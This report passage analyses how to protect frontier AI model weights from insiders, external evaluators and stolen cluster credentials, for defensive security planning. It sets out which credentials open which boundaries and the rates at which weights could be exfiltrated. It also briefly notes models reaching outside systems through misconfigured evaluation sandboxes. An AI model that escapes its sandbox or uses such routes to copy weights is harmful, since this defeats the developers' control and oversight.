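Anthropic gives the clearest public limit, saying that the protections described in its August 2026 risk report are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. When Anthropic introduced those protections in May 2025, its policy used "sophisticated" for insiders with access to systems that process model weights. If the term still has that meaning, the protections are not meant to stop weight users and many administrators, even if copying the weights takes them little technical skill. Among insiders, only experimenters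 and staff with no cluster access would still be covered.

On that reading, Anthropic's commitment covers roughly the same insiders that job isolation constrains. The company's other controls, including its bandwidth limits, could hinder an insider who uses the weights for work, but it does not claim that they are enough to stop a sophisticated one. Customers and regulators therefore should not treat Anthropic's security standard as protection against a dishonest member of a research team with access to the weights.

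OpenAI has described controls but has been less specific about whom they stop. Its 2024 approval rule for weight storage and the cuts to standing privileges it reported in August 2026 both apply to authorized access, so they could hinder someone who is allowed to use the weights and whom job isolation would not stop. But OpenAI has not said which kinds of insider the controls should stop, so outside readers cannot tell what would count as a failure.

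The draft SL5 standard goes further than the published positions of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but the draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement, so their help does not commit either company to its rules.

A developer could make its commitment testable by stating it separately for each kind of access. For experimenters, it could promise that no single employee without permission to read the weights can obtain them from a job. For weight users, it could state how many people can copy a full model without anyone's help, and set a target of zero. For administrators, it could state how many would have to cooperate to change the boundary and delete the record of the change.

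## Admitting external evaluators to shared hardware

An external evaluator is an outside organization that tests a developer's models, usually for dangerous abilities or unintended behaviour. Evaluators bring code the developer didn't write, and some now have desks and accounts inside the company. This doesn't make them hostile, but anyone who breaks into an evaluator's systems, or abuses a position on its staff, gains whatever access the evaluator has.

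### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What the evaluator can test | Path to the weights | What job isolation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to the model | Answers, reasoning and refusals; sometimes fine-tuning and internal values | Outputs that reveal too much; flaws in the serving software | Little, because the evaluator has no job on the cluster |
| Supervised work on the premises | Internal code, logs, training records and monitoring | Anything the visitor's account and device can reach | Holds the visitor to an experimenter's limits |
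| Jobs on the cluster | Methods the evaluator wrote itself, including work on the model's internals | Every path open to an ordinary job; direct reading if the job loads the weights | Confines the evaluator to one model and one way out |
| Copy of the weights | Anything | None needed | Nothing |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only what the model writes, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access provides all the activations (the values that parts of the model produce as it works) and the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. Some of the methods that go beyond black-box access can run through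 an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that gave evaluators access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. The outputs of such an interface may reveal too much about the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can expose details of its architecture, and that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct its parameters. The developer can address this risk by limiting what the interface returns, as with the restricted interfaces for its own researchers.

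Interface access is also easy to withdraw, because a developer can cancel an evaluator's key if it is stolen. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access only to public models.

Evaluators who work on the premises can see the systems around the model. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, reports that both researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. An escort can stop a visitor from plugging in a drive but is unlikely to understand every command the visitor types, so the visitor's account also needs technical limits.

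Giving evaluators a copy of the weights lets them run any test, but the developer loses control of that copy. Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024 both leaked through authorized recipients. If Meta had given its approved researchers access through an interface instead, they would have had no file to pass on, although they could have done less with the model. A hidden mark in each recipient's copy might identify the source of a leak, but only after the leak has happened.

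### Why an evaluator resembles a cloud customer

Unlike a colleague, an external evaluator needs access to little besides the model under test. The developer can therefore use the cloud provider's rule for evaluators, denying all access by default and approving each exception.

The evaluator's staff work for another employer, which may soon test a rival's models. The developer cannot discipline them and has to rely on a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their companies could take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion include having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Neither measure replaces a technical boundary, which also works when an honest evaluator runs a malicious software package.

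Misconfigured evaluation environments let models reach outside systems in 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that some of these cases occurred in tests by two external partners. Jobs that an evaluator runs on the developer's cluster should therefore have no open route to the internet, even if the evaluator asks for one.

### Keeping test questions from the developer

Cloud customers expect protection from the provider as well as from each other, and evaluators working on a developer's cluster may need the same. If test questions reach the developer's training data, a later model can score well by recalling the answers. A developer that has seen the questions might also adjust a model until it passes, without making it safer in general.

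Ordinary job isolation stops researchers running other jobs from reading the evaluator's test questions, but it doesn't stop the developer's administrators. Supervision can expose the questions further, because an observer who watches the evaluator's screen to protect the weights can also read the questions.

Evaluators can protect some of their material without special hardware by keeping the answer key and the scoring program on their own machines. The developer's logs will still contain the questions, so the evaluator should treat each question as exposed after its first use. An evaluator that has 1,000 questions and uses 200 new ones for each model can test five models before repeating a question. The developer can also keep the logs where its training teams cannot read them and let the evaluator see the record of who opened them.

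Confidential computing could protect the questions better, but current accelerators do not meet the draft SL5 standard. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations.

The developer has good reason to inspect any code that runs near its weights, but the evaluator also has good reason to keep its test secret, and its code may contain the test. They can resolve much of this conflict by separating the test from the code. The developer reviews and signs a general program that loads questions from an encrypted file, and the evaluator supplies the file. The program must treat the file purely as data, because otherwise the evaluator could use it to run unreviewed code.

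The results raise a similar problem, because they may quote the questions. The developer can cap the size of the results and restrict where they go without reading them.

### Fine-tuning a model and inspecting its activity

Suppose an evaluator wants to fine-tune an unreleased trillion-parameter model to see whether training brings out a dangerous ability, and then record the model's activations while it answers test questions. The developer could provide an interface, an isolated group of machines in its cluster, or separate hardware.

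Giving evaluators an interface like the one the developer's own researchers use is the safest choice for the weights. Charnock and colleagues class both tasks as grey-box access, so neither requires full access to the model. However, the developer sees the training data, and the evaluator can use only the methods the interface supports.

The volume of activations is also a problem. If the model has 60 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte values per token, a complete record takes 1.2 MB per token, or 1.2 GB for a 1,000-token answer. That exceeds the 1 GB daily limit of the restricted interface in the earlier example. If the evaluator records only one layer, it can collect 50 such answers a day, which is enough for some studies but not for a search through the whole model.

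An evaluator given an isolated group of machines can analyse the model's activations on those machines and take away only the findings. Ordinary fine-tuning of this model needs about 12 TB of accelerator memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. At 180 GB per accelerator, that takes at least 67 accelerators, or nine machines with eight each. Lighter methods, which train a small set of added numbers, need far fewer. According to Charnock and colleagues, 20 business days is the expected length of most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. A developer with thousands of accelerators can spare nine machines for that long.

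The evaluator's machines should have their own fabric partition, stay out of the default one, and have network rules that hold even if the evaluator's code takes control of a host. No other job should run on these machines, since containers that share a host are too weak a boundary here. A service in the weight tier copies one model onto them, and they never get permission to read the checkpoint store.

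Code inside the group can read that model's weights, so the cap on outgoing data has to prevent their theft. At 100 MB a day, the evaluator could take out 2 GB over 20 days. That is 1 percent of such a model's effective size, which is 200 GB under RAND's cautious assumption. When the work ends, the developer should delete the fine-tuned versions and clear the machines. A version trained to display a dangerous ability needs at least as much protection as the original.

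Separate hardware suits classified test material or a cluster whose boundaries have failed their tests. However, it adds another full copy of the weights to guard, and if the evaluator needs the hardware for four weeks each quarter, it sits idle for more than two-thirds of the year. If the developer ran the hardware, its administrators could read the test material, while an evaluator that ran it would in effect hold a copy of the weights. A third party could run it if both sides trust that party or can verify what the machines do.

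For this evaluation, the isolated group is the best choice, because the interface restricts the research too much and separate hardware costs more than the extra protection is worth. This choice depends on the boundary passing tests in both directions. A red team with full control of the evaluator's machines should be unable to reach any other job or send out more data than the cap allows. A second team should try to read the evaluator's questions, first from an ordinary researcher's account and then from an administrator's. If the administrator's account can read them, the evaluator needs to know before bringing its questions to the cluster.

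### Evaluations in 2025 and early 2026

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which both government institutes tested the security of the company's products and its safeguards against biological misuse.

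External evaluators often had only brief access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Little public detail exists about which machines ran the UK institute's tests or who at the developers could read its questions.

Evaluators worked more closely with developers' own systems in 2026. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and one from Redwood worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

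Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. If Apollo is right, useful evaluation requires access to unfinished models and internal systems, which a developer has the most reason to restrict for outsiders.

### The September pledges and what followed

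In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published on 15 October. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Withholding the architecture gives the weights some protection, but would make it difficult to study a model's internals in detail. Anthropic is planning three tiers of access. METR is in the highest, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow assignment in the lowest.

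OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as needed. Receiving a checkpoint may not mean getting a copy of the weights. Apollo's six researchers, for example, can send queries to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information for security reasons.

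Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms for admitting evaluators. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work on OpenAI's premises, using OpenAI's devices and infrastructure. OpenAI approves each person and decides any request for more access. Transluce can use some of its own tools and evaluations, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the programme's assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

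Narrow access may disappoint researchers but help protect the weights, though the published terms are too vague to judge either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's "agreed access" and Goodfire's "deep access" have no public definition. Goodfire's case matters most for job isolation because, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its researchers will use their own platform to analyse model internals. That is close to the worked example, but the published terms don't make clear whether the platform will run beside the weights or receive activations through an interface.

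OpenAI has also promised Apollo and Transluce computing power for independent tests, but has not made clear whether the tests will share machines with other jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts the research cluster off from the internet. These are controls on models, and it is unclear whether evaluators' programs run behind them. Since Transluce will work on OpenAI's infrastructure, it should also ask which administrators can read its evaluations.

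## Judging the objection that cluster credentials defeat isolation

An intruder who can instruct the scheduler, the storage service or the fabric manager doesn't have to break through a partition, because they can change the partition itself. Every boundary between jobs is a setting in some system, such as an entry in a partition table, a permission on a file or a rule about who may start which job. Jobs start and end all day, so somebody must be able to change these settings. A thief with that person's credential can add a machine to the weight tier, let an experiment read the checkpoints, or start a job under an identity that already has permission, and each system will treat the instruction as legitimate. If the objection is right, a skilled thief will go after administrators' credentials however many partitions the developer has, and finer isolation will slow down only the researchers.

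Nobody appears to have published the objection in this exact form. The closest source is FAI's February 2026 gap analysis. Its findings about heavy internal traffic and the management plane together suggest that internal boundaries are weak and that the systems controlling them are a better target.

FAI recommends isolating the management networks and does not conclude that isolation is futile. Its point about traffic volume applies mainly to firewalls and inspection equipment that all traffic has to pass through, because storage permissions and partition keys do not create such a bottleneck.

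### What each credential opens

The term "cluster credential" covers everything from a token that expires with its job to an account that can reconfigure the fabric, and the objection doesn't distinguish between them. The table shows what a thief could do with six kinds of credential on a cluster that has a weight tier, fabric partitions and a separate storage token for each job. "Holds" means that the boundary still keeps the thief away from the weights, and "opens" means that the thief can pass through it as an authorized user.

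| Stolen credential | Storage permissions | Fabric partition | Scheduler's rules | What can still stop a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment's token | Holds | Holds | Holds | All three boundaries |
| Researcher's account | Holds, except for models the researcher may read | Holds, except in tiers where the researcher may run jobs | Holds, with the same exception | Restricted interfaces; access limited by project |
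| Project service account | Holds outside the project | Holds outside the project | Holds outside the project | A separate account for each task |
| Storage administrator | Opens | Holds, but the thief doesn't need the fabric | Holds, but the thief doesn't need a job | Encryption keys that another team controls |
| Scheduler administrator | Opens, through a job with a privileged identity | Opens, through a job placed in the weight tier | Opens | Checks for signed code that the scheduler cannot switch off |
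| Fabric administrator | Holds, unless the file servers trust their clients | Opens | Holds | Storage tokens; memory access keys |

The objection fails if the stolen credential is an experiment's token. The token gives the thief the same access the experiment had, and the developer built the boundaries to contain a job with that access.

Whether a stolen researcher's account defeats isolation depends on whether that researcher can read raw weights. Suppose a developer has 300 researchers, of whom 20 can. On a flat cluster, any of the 300 accounts would give a thief the weights. With isolation, only those 20 would, so a thief who deceives a researcher at random will probably get an account that can't reach the weights. A thief who knows the company will target the 20, but then has only 20 people to try instead of 300.

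Programs use project service accounts for tasks such as fetching each night's checkpoint for testing. Each account should reach only its own project, but many have much wider permissions. In 2023, a CISA red team tested a large US federal agency by imitating state-sponsored attackers. One service account belonged to a security scanner that logged in to every server in a group, and its password gave the team unrestricted control of those servers. Developers should therefore check what each service account can do before treating it as a minor credential.

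The objection holds for the three administrators. A storage administrator can read the checkpoints even if every fabric partition remains intact. The scheduler administrator's credential is the most dangerous of the six, because it opens all three boundaries. A thief with a fabric administrator's credential has defeated the partition but doesn't yet have the weights. The same analysis applies to an insider who already has an administrator's credential.

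### From a single machine to an administrator's credential

The objection also assumes that a thief who starts inside a job can obtain an administrator's credential. Isolation partly determines how often that happens, because the thief has to find the credential and then reach a system that accepts it.

CISA's 2023 test supports both sides of the argument. The red team first took control of every server in a group running the Solaris operating system, but it could not move from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no credentials for it. The team then got into the Windows network separately by phishing an employee. On an open administrative file share, it found a former employee's password list, which included privileged-account passwords that nobody had changed in over eight years. It eventually used these to take over the domain, the central directory that controls the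 network's accounts and computers.

The team could not cross between the two networks until it had credentials for the other side, and then it showed that it could cross without anyone noticing. CISA adds that a real attacker could probably have crossed from the Solaris servers anyway, by guessing weak passwords for long enough or by using credentials from earlier leaks. A developer therefore gains little against a patient intruder by separating a weight tier from its general experiments if the same administrator accounts work in both.

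Other published tests also support the objection. In a November 2024 CISA report quoted by MeriTalk, a red team passed through the buffer zone at the edge of a network and took over the whole domain. CISA published tests of two more organizations in August 2026, and *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team achieved full domain compromise at both. Counting the 2023 test, red teams compromised all four organizations.

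The four-out-of-four result does not generalize to all organizations, because the two tested most recently had asked for the test and CISA rarely publishes such reports. The red team also did less well in an earlier test. CISA (2023) describes a 2022 assessment of a large infrastructure organization in which the team moved between several sites, but prompts for a second login factor kept it out of one sensitive business system. The team had a workable plan for reaching another but ran out of time.

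Statistics on real intrusions are harder to apply to the objection. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, spent more than 500,000 hours on such cases in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders got in through software flaws in 32 percent of cases, voice phishing (deceiving someone by telephone) in 11 percent and an earlier compromise in 10 percent. SecurityWeek adds two figures from the same research, 9 percent for stolen credentials and 6 percent for email phishing. Stolen credentials would account for only 26 percent of cases even if every phishing case were counted among them.

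These figures cover only the first step of an intrusion. If an intruder enters through a software flaw and steals an administrator's password an hour later, the case still counts as a software-flaw intrusion. The figures are therefore some evidence that most intruders start without a valid credential, but they don't show how many obtain one later. They also leave out cases in which investigators never found the way in, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* makes clear for the voice-phishing figure.

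The 22 seconds in that title matter more for job isolation. Criminal groups now specialize, with one group breaking in and passing the access to another. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, often because the first group installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a hostile package will do only what its author programmed, because a more skilled group could be using the same access almost immediately.

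Isolation can leave that group with fewer credentials to find. For example, a sandbox without administrative file shares would keep a forgotten password list like the federal agency's out of reach.

### More steps and more chances of detection

An intruder who reaches an isolation boundary has to search for credentials, try them, and change a setting or start an unusual job. These extra steps can trigger alerts, but they help the security team only if somebody responds.

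*Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) describes how two organizations in CISA's August 2026 report responded to a red team. Security staff at a government body received low- and medium-severity alerts about the team but did not act on them. Thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. A water-sector organization quarantined the first three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA then asked its contacts there for a machine with the access the team would have had if nobody had noticed. From that machine, the team reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources. Defenders caught the team again at a gateway machine in the buffer zone in front of the industrial equipment.

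A two-minute response would still be too slow to stop a 40-second copy of the weights inside a cluster, but it could stop an intruder who is still looking for an administrator's credential. The most useful alerts are therefore those that fire well before anyone touches the weights, such as when an experiment tries to connect to the scheduler's administrative interface. Ordinary experiments have no reason to do this, so such an alert should produce few false alarms.

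Extra steps don't guarantee detection. Mandiant's median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days in 2025, but 122 days for espionage cases. At the federal agency, the red team went unnoticed for about five months. One afternoon, a fault in one of the team's tools caused 8 GB of continuous traffic, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. Under RAND's cautious assumption, a 2 TB model has an effective size of 200 GB. A thief who could send out 8 GB every afternoon would need 25 afternoons to take it.

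Defenders who detect an intrusion also have to cancel the stolen access tokens. Both organizations in the 2026 report lacked a process for doing this. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* points out that this left cloud access available even after defenders had contained the red team elsewhere. An AI developer could make the same mistake by shutting down a compromised experiment but leaving its storage token active. The team that runs the cluster should be able to use one command to cancel every token a job or person holds, and should practise doing so.

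### Isolating the management plane

Attackers already use the management plane to get around boundaries in other systems. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 systematically targeted backup systems, identity services and the software that manages virtual machines. An attacker who controls the hypervisor, or the storage beneath it, can disable every virtual machine on it at once without breaking into any of them, even if the defences inside each one work perfectly. A thief with control of an AI cluster's scheduler would have a similar advantage.

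But the management plane can also have its own boundary. FAI recommends treating it as a "Tier-0" network, the class reserved for systems that control everything else. Kutscher gives the same advice for virtualization platforms. FAI's measures include isolating the management networks, hardening access to the small controllers on each server's board, and vetting firmware suppliers.

A research cluster's scheduler should therefore have two separate interfaces. Researchers and their jobs can reach the first, which accepts new jobs and reports on their progress. The second changes permissions and assigns machines to tiers, and it accepts connections only from administrators' own workstations on a separate management network. A thief who finds an administrator's key inside an experiment then can't use it without also gaining access to the management network.

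CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) sets out the principle behind this arrangement. Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones and controls the connections between them. In the version CISA describes, access can depend on the device, the time and the state of the connection as well as the user's identity. Someone on a known company device during working hours may get different access from someone using the same account at night from an unknown device abroad. This answers the claim that a boundary admits anyone with the right credential, because a credential alone is no longer enough.

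A partial version of this failed at the federal agency, which made administrators log in through gateway machines and kept some groups of administrators on separate ones. But server administrators and domain administrators occasionally shared a gateway. The red team compromised a shared gateway using a server administrator's credentials, waited for a domain administrator to log in, and took over that session. The agency's most sensitive servers also had no noticeable extra restrictions on who could connect to them. CISA advised allowing administration of such servers only from designated accounts and specific workstations or network zones, which would also make abnormal activity easier to see.

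Staff also need to notice when the boundary changes. The red team added exceptions to a firewall on one of the agency's central servers and then removed them, and the monitoring system detected neither change. The logs that administrators cannot alter should also cover every change to a partition, storage permission or scheduler rule, so that staff can check each change against an approved request. A thief with a fabric administrator's credential could still open the boundary, but the logs would record the change.

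The management plane can never be completely separate, because the scheduler has to exchange messages with every machine it controls. A flaw in the software that handles these messages could let an intruder get from an ordinary job into the management plane. CISA's 2025 guidance advises organizations to work out how an attacker could bypass each form of segmentation, and to monitor that route if they can't block it. For a scheduler, that means monitoring the connection from the job machines.

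Some boundaries depend less on credentials because they are physical. *Thomson: Continual Learning of Frontier Models for SovereignAI*, cited here as *Thomson* (2026), describes a developer that runs model-written code in a separate evaluation cluster. Its sandboxes have no route to internal systems or the internet, and the separation does not rest on "policy alone". A thief who controlled one of those sandboxes could not reach the training machines by changing a rule inside it. However, the developer's primary cluster hosts the control plane and services the rest of the platform depends on, so an administrator's credential for that cluster would still be very valuable to a thief.

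Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how fast data can leave the zone that holds the weights. Larger transfers would have to be carried on encrypted storage devices. Because no cluster credential can raise a physical limit, their draft standard relies on it to prevent theft even if other measures fail. The limit does not isolate jobs from one another, but it can protect the weights even after a thief has used a stolen administrator's credential to open every boundary between jobs.

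### How much carries over from office networks

The red-team reports and Mandiant's figures come mostly from ordinary organizations, and no comparable public evidence exists for frontier training clusters. Some of the evidence still applies well to AI developers. Their researchers have office laptops and telephones, so an attacker can deceive them in the same ways and steal their accounts. AI developers also have service accounts, forgotten password files and administrators who use one machine for several purposes.

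The agency's Solaris servers may be a better comparison with a research cluster than its Windows network. Accounts and permissions were mostly the same on every server, and some of the shared file systems relied on the client machine to identify the user. Once the red team had one privileged account, it could move through much of the group and open every file on those file systems. A research cluster with the same setup could fail in the same way inside a single tier.

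Detection is less likely to carry over from ordinary organizations to training clusters. FAI warns that the usual monitoring techniques may not be feasible at a cluster's data rates. Quarantining an employee's workstation interrupts one person's work for a few hours, while quarantining one machine in a cluster can interrupt a training run on thousands of accelerators. Staff may therefore wait for more evidence before acting, which gives the intruder more time. A developer can reduce this hesitation by deciding in advance which alerts justify stopping a run.

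CISA's microsegmentation guidance has a similar limit. CISA presents it as suitable for any technology environment, but the enforcement tools it lists include firewalls, host software and container platform controls, and rules enforced on the host don't cover RDMA traffic on the fabric. CISA also says microsegmentation adds to other controls rather than replacing them. The guidance is good evidence that limiting movement between systems is sensible, but it doesn't measure how many thefts this prevents.

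### A model with illustrative numbers

How much the objection matters depends on three numbers: the share of theft attempts that start with job-level access, the share of those in which the attacker first obtains an administrator's credential, and the share of the remaining job-level attempts that isolation stops. Multiplying the first number by one minus the second, and then by the third, gives the share of thefts that isolation prevents. The calculation assumes that every attempt would have the same chance of success without isolation, and the values below are invented for illustration.

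| Attempts that start at job level | Of those, attackers who first gain administrator credentials | Remaining job-level attempts that isolation stops | Reduction in thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 80% | 48% |
| 60% | Half | 80% | 24% |
| 20% | None | 80% | 16% |

In the first case, 60 of every 100 attempts start inside a job, and isolation stops 80 percent of them, or 48. If half of those 60 attackers first gain administrator credentials, isolation can stop only 24 of the remaining 30 attempts. If only 20 attempts start inside a job and no attacker escalates, isolation stops 16. A developer with excellent isolation could therefore still see little benefit, because most attempts may not need to cross a job's boundary.

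The second case treats the share of attackers who escalate as fixed. If isolating the management plane and keeping credentials out of jobs reduced that share from half to a quarter, isolation would stop 80 percent of 45 attempts, or 36. The reduction in thefts would rise from 24 to 36 percent even if the boundaries between jobs stayed the same. The main practical lesson of the objection is that once those boundaries work reasonably well, protecting administrator credentials may prevent more thefts than dividing the jobs more finely.

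The model overstates the benefit of isolation if attackers who are stopped try again. If a third of the 48 stopped in the first case return with an administrator's credential and succeed, the reduction falls from 48 percent to 32. A criminal group with other potential victims may give up, but a state that wants one particular AI model probably won't.

The most plausible values differ by attacker. Automated code in a hostile package is closer to the first case because it can rarely identify which credentials matter on a particular cluster, although it would move towards the second if it quickly passed access to a skilled group. CISA's published tests suggest that well over half of skilled teams with months to work could escalate if the developer protects its administrator accounts no better than the tested organizations did. Isolation between jobs would then prevent few thefts by such teams.

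A developer can estimate one of the invented numbers by having a red team start from an ordinary job several times and counting how often it obtains an administrator's credential. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If five succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent, even if the attempts are independent. With the other values from the first case, the reduction in thefts could then be anywhere from 38 percent, at the lowest success rate, to 10 percent, at the highest. The routes the team found are more useful than the exact rate, because the developer can close each one.

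## Deciding how much effort job isolation deserves

Engineers who spend a month dividing a cluster more finely cannot spend it deleting stray checkpoints or protecting administrators' credentials. They could also spend that month on any of four close alternatives to job isolation: keeping fewer copies of the weights, confining them to a weight enclave, limiting how fast data can leave, or using accelerators that hide the weights from their host machines.

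### Five controls against four threats

Expert opinion is little help in ranking these controls. RAND found that its interviewees agreed more on which measures belong at each security level than on which ones contribute most to security. The ratings below are therefore based on how each control works, and a developer's own tests could show that any of them is wrong.

| Control | Compromised code | Insiders | Evaluators | Stolen administrator credentials |
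|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job isolation | Strong if the code starts in a job without weights | Strong against experimenters, weak against weight users | Strong for jobs the evaluator runs | Weak |
| Fewer copies | Partial: fewer places to find weights | Partial: fewer people can reach a copy | Strong if an interface replaces a handed-over copy | Partial: fewer systems hold a copy |
| Weight enclave | Strong against unsigned code | Strong against experimenters, partial against weight users | Strong, but bars the evaluator's unreviewed code | Partial: fails if the thief can also sign code |
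| Egress limit | Partial: slows removal, not internal copying | Partial: does not stop someone carrying out a drive | Strong if the evaluation needs little output | Strong if the cap is physical, weak if it is a setting |
| Confidential computing | Partial: hides weights from a compromised host | Strong against host administrators, weak against weight users | Partial: fails if the evaluator's code may read the weights | Partial: fails if the thief controls the keys |

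Job isolation and the weight enclave work best against the same threats, so a developer that already has one gains less by adding the other. Adding a physical egress limit to job isolation helps more, because the limit still works after a thief has taken over an administrator's account.

### Keeping fewer copies

Deleting copies usually takes the least effort of the five controls, and the other four depend on it. An enclave protects only the weights inside it, and an egress limit around one zone doesn't protect a copy that a researcher left in another. RAND calls centralizing the copies on a few monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls.

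Suppose a developer keeps copies of the weights in 12 places, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of theft in a year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is 11.4 percent. If better job isolation halved the risk at every place, that chance would fall to 5.8 percent. Deleting the copies in nine of the places would lower it to 3 percent without any new isolation, and doing both would lower it to 1.5 percent. Deletion may reduce the risk more than this, because forgotten copies tend to have the weakest protection.

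The number of places where weights are stored matters more than the number of checkpoint files. Keeping fifty checkpoints in one store under one set of permissions is only slightly riskier than keeping one, since anyone who can read one can read them all.

A developer can delete unneeded backups and copies of its weights left over from old experiments, but the copies in daily use still need another control. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts weights with cryptocurrency keys, which their owners can store offline. Weights have to be online so that customers can use the model and researchers can train new ones.

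### The weight enclave in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026) draws its strictest boundary around the weights rather than around every job. Thiergart and colleagues place weight enclaves inside a network that has no connection to the outside world. The enclaves are for "covered models", whose capabilities pass a threshold the developer sets. Less risky models can stay outside the enclaves.

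A researcher writes a program in the wider network, where unreviewed code is allowed. Before the program can enter the enclave, it goes through testing designed with attacks by states in mind, and the developer signs the approved version with a cryptographic key. Machines in the enclave check the signature and run only signed code. The draft also bars interactive coding environments from the enclave, so nobody can type and run new commands beside the weights.

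Experiments written by AI models run outside the enclave, in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. For instance, a covered model inside the enclave could send out only a written plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could turn the plan into code and run it.

In the earlier example, where 20 of a cluster's 500 jobs hold weights, the enclave would contain those 20. Its boundary would change only when machines or approved programs changed, whereas a boundary around every job changes all day. The other 480 jobs could keep using new packages without putting unreviewed code next to the weights.

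The enclave doesn't remove the need for job isolation. AI-written experiments still need to be confined individually, partly because the draft also protects research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. Inside the enclave, one approved program with a hidden flaw could still reach other jobs. A thief might also attack the signing system, since a valid signature would let malicious code run with direct access to the weights. The cluster's administrators should therefore not be the people who approve code, and signing should require two people.

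In 2024, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible isolation to complete disconnection. Flexible isolation lets AI systems work while cut off from the internet and other untrusted networks. OpenAI reasoned that somebody always has to manage the machines, which requires access. The SL5 draft also has managed interfaces into its enclaves, so the two positions differ less than the word "airgap" suggests. In practice, protection depends on what those interfaces let through.

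### Research that an enclave would slow

Debugging would suffer first. When a large training run fails, an engineer normally logs in, inspects the program's state and tries one fix after another. In an enclave, each new diagnostic program needs testing and a signature. If approval takes four hours and the fault takes ten attempts to find, the engineer waits 40 hours. Practising on a smaller model outside the enclave would avoid some of those attempts, but some faults appear only at full scale.

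Interpretability researchers would face similar delays whenever they wanted to run new analysis code on a covered model. Automated research could be even harder to accommodate. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, and such a company's agents might propose 1,000 variants of a training method in a day. People could not review 1,000 programs, but they could review one general training program that accepts the variants as settings. That program could not test any idea that its settings could not express.

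The rules on location would also restrict training across several data centers. Each enclave must sit in one facility, no network may join two enclaves directly, and large transfers must travel on encrypted drives. Training normally exchanges gradients at every step, so two sites would exchange them 2,880 times a day if a step takes 30 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning with one exchange a day by physical delivery. They acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under these rules and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to relax them.

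These burdens fall on work with the most capable models, so they depend on where a developer sets the capability threshold. Covering only the newest model would leave most researchers unaffected, while covering every model from the past two years would send far more routine work through review.

### Egress limits and their arithmetic

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a zone in a given time. The shortest possible time to copy out a full 2 TB model is its size divided by the speed of the outgoing link. The last two columns cover smaller copies that a thief might accept, and the final column uses RAND's cautious assumption about effective size.

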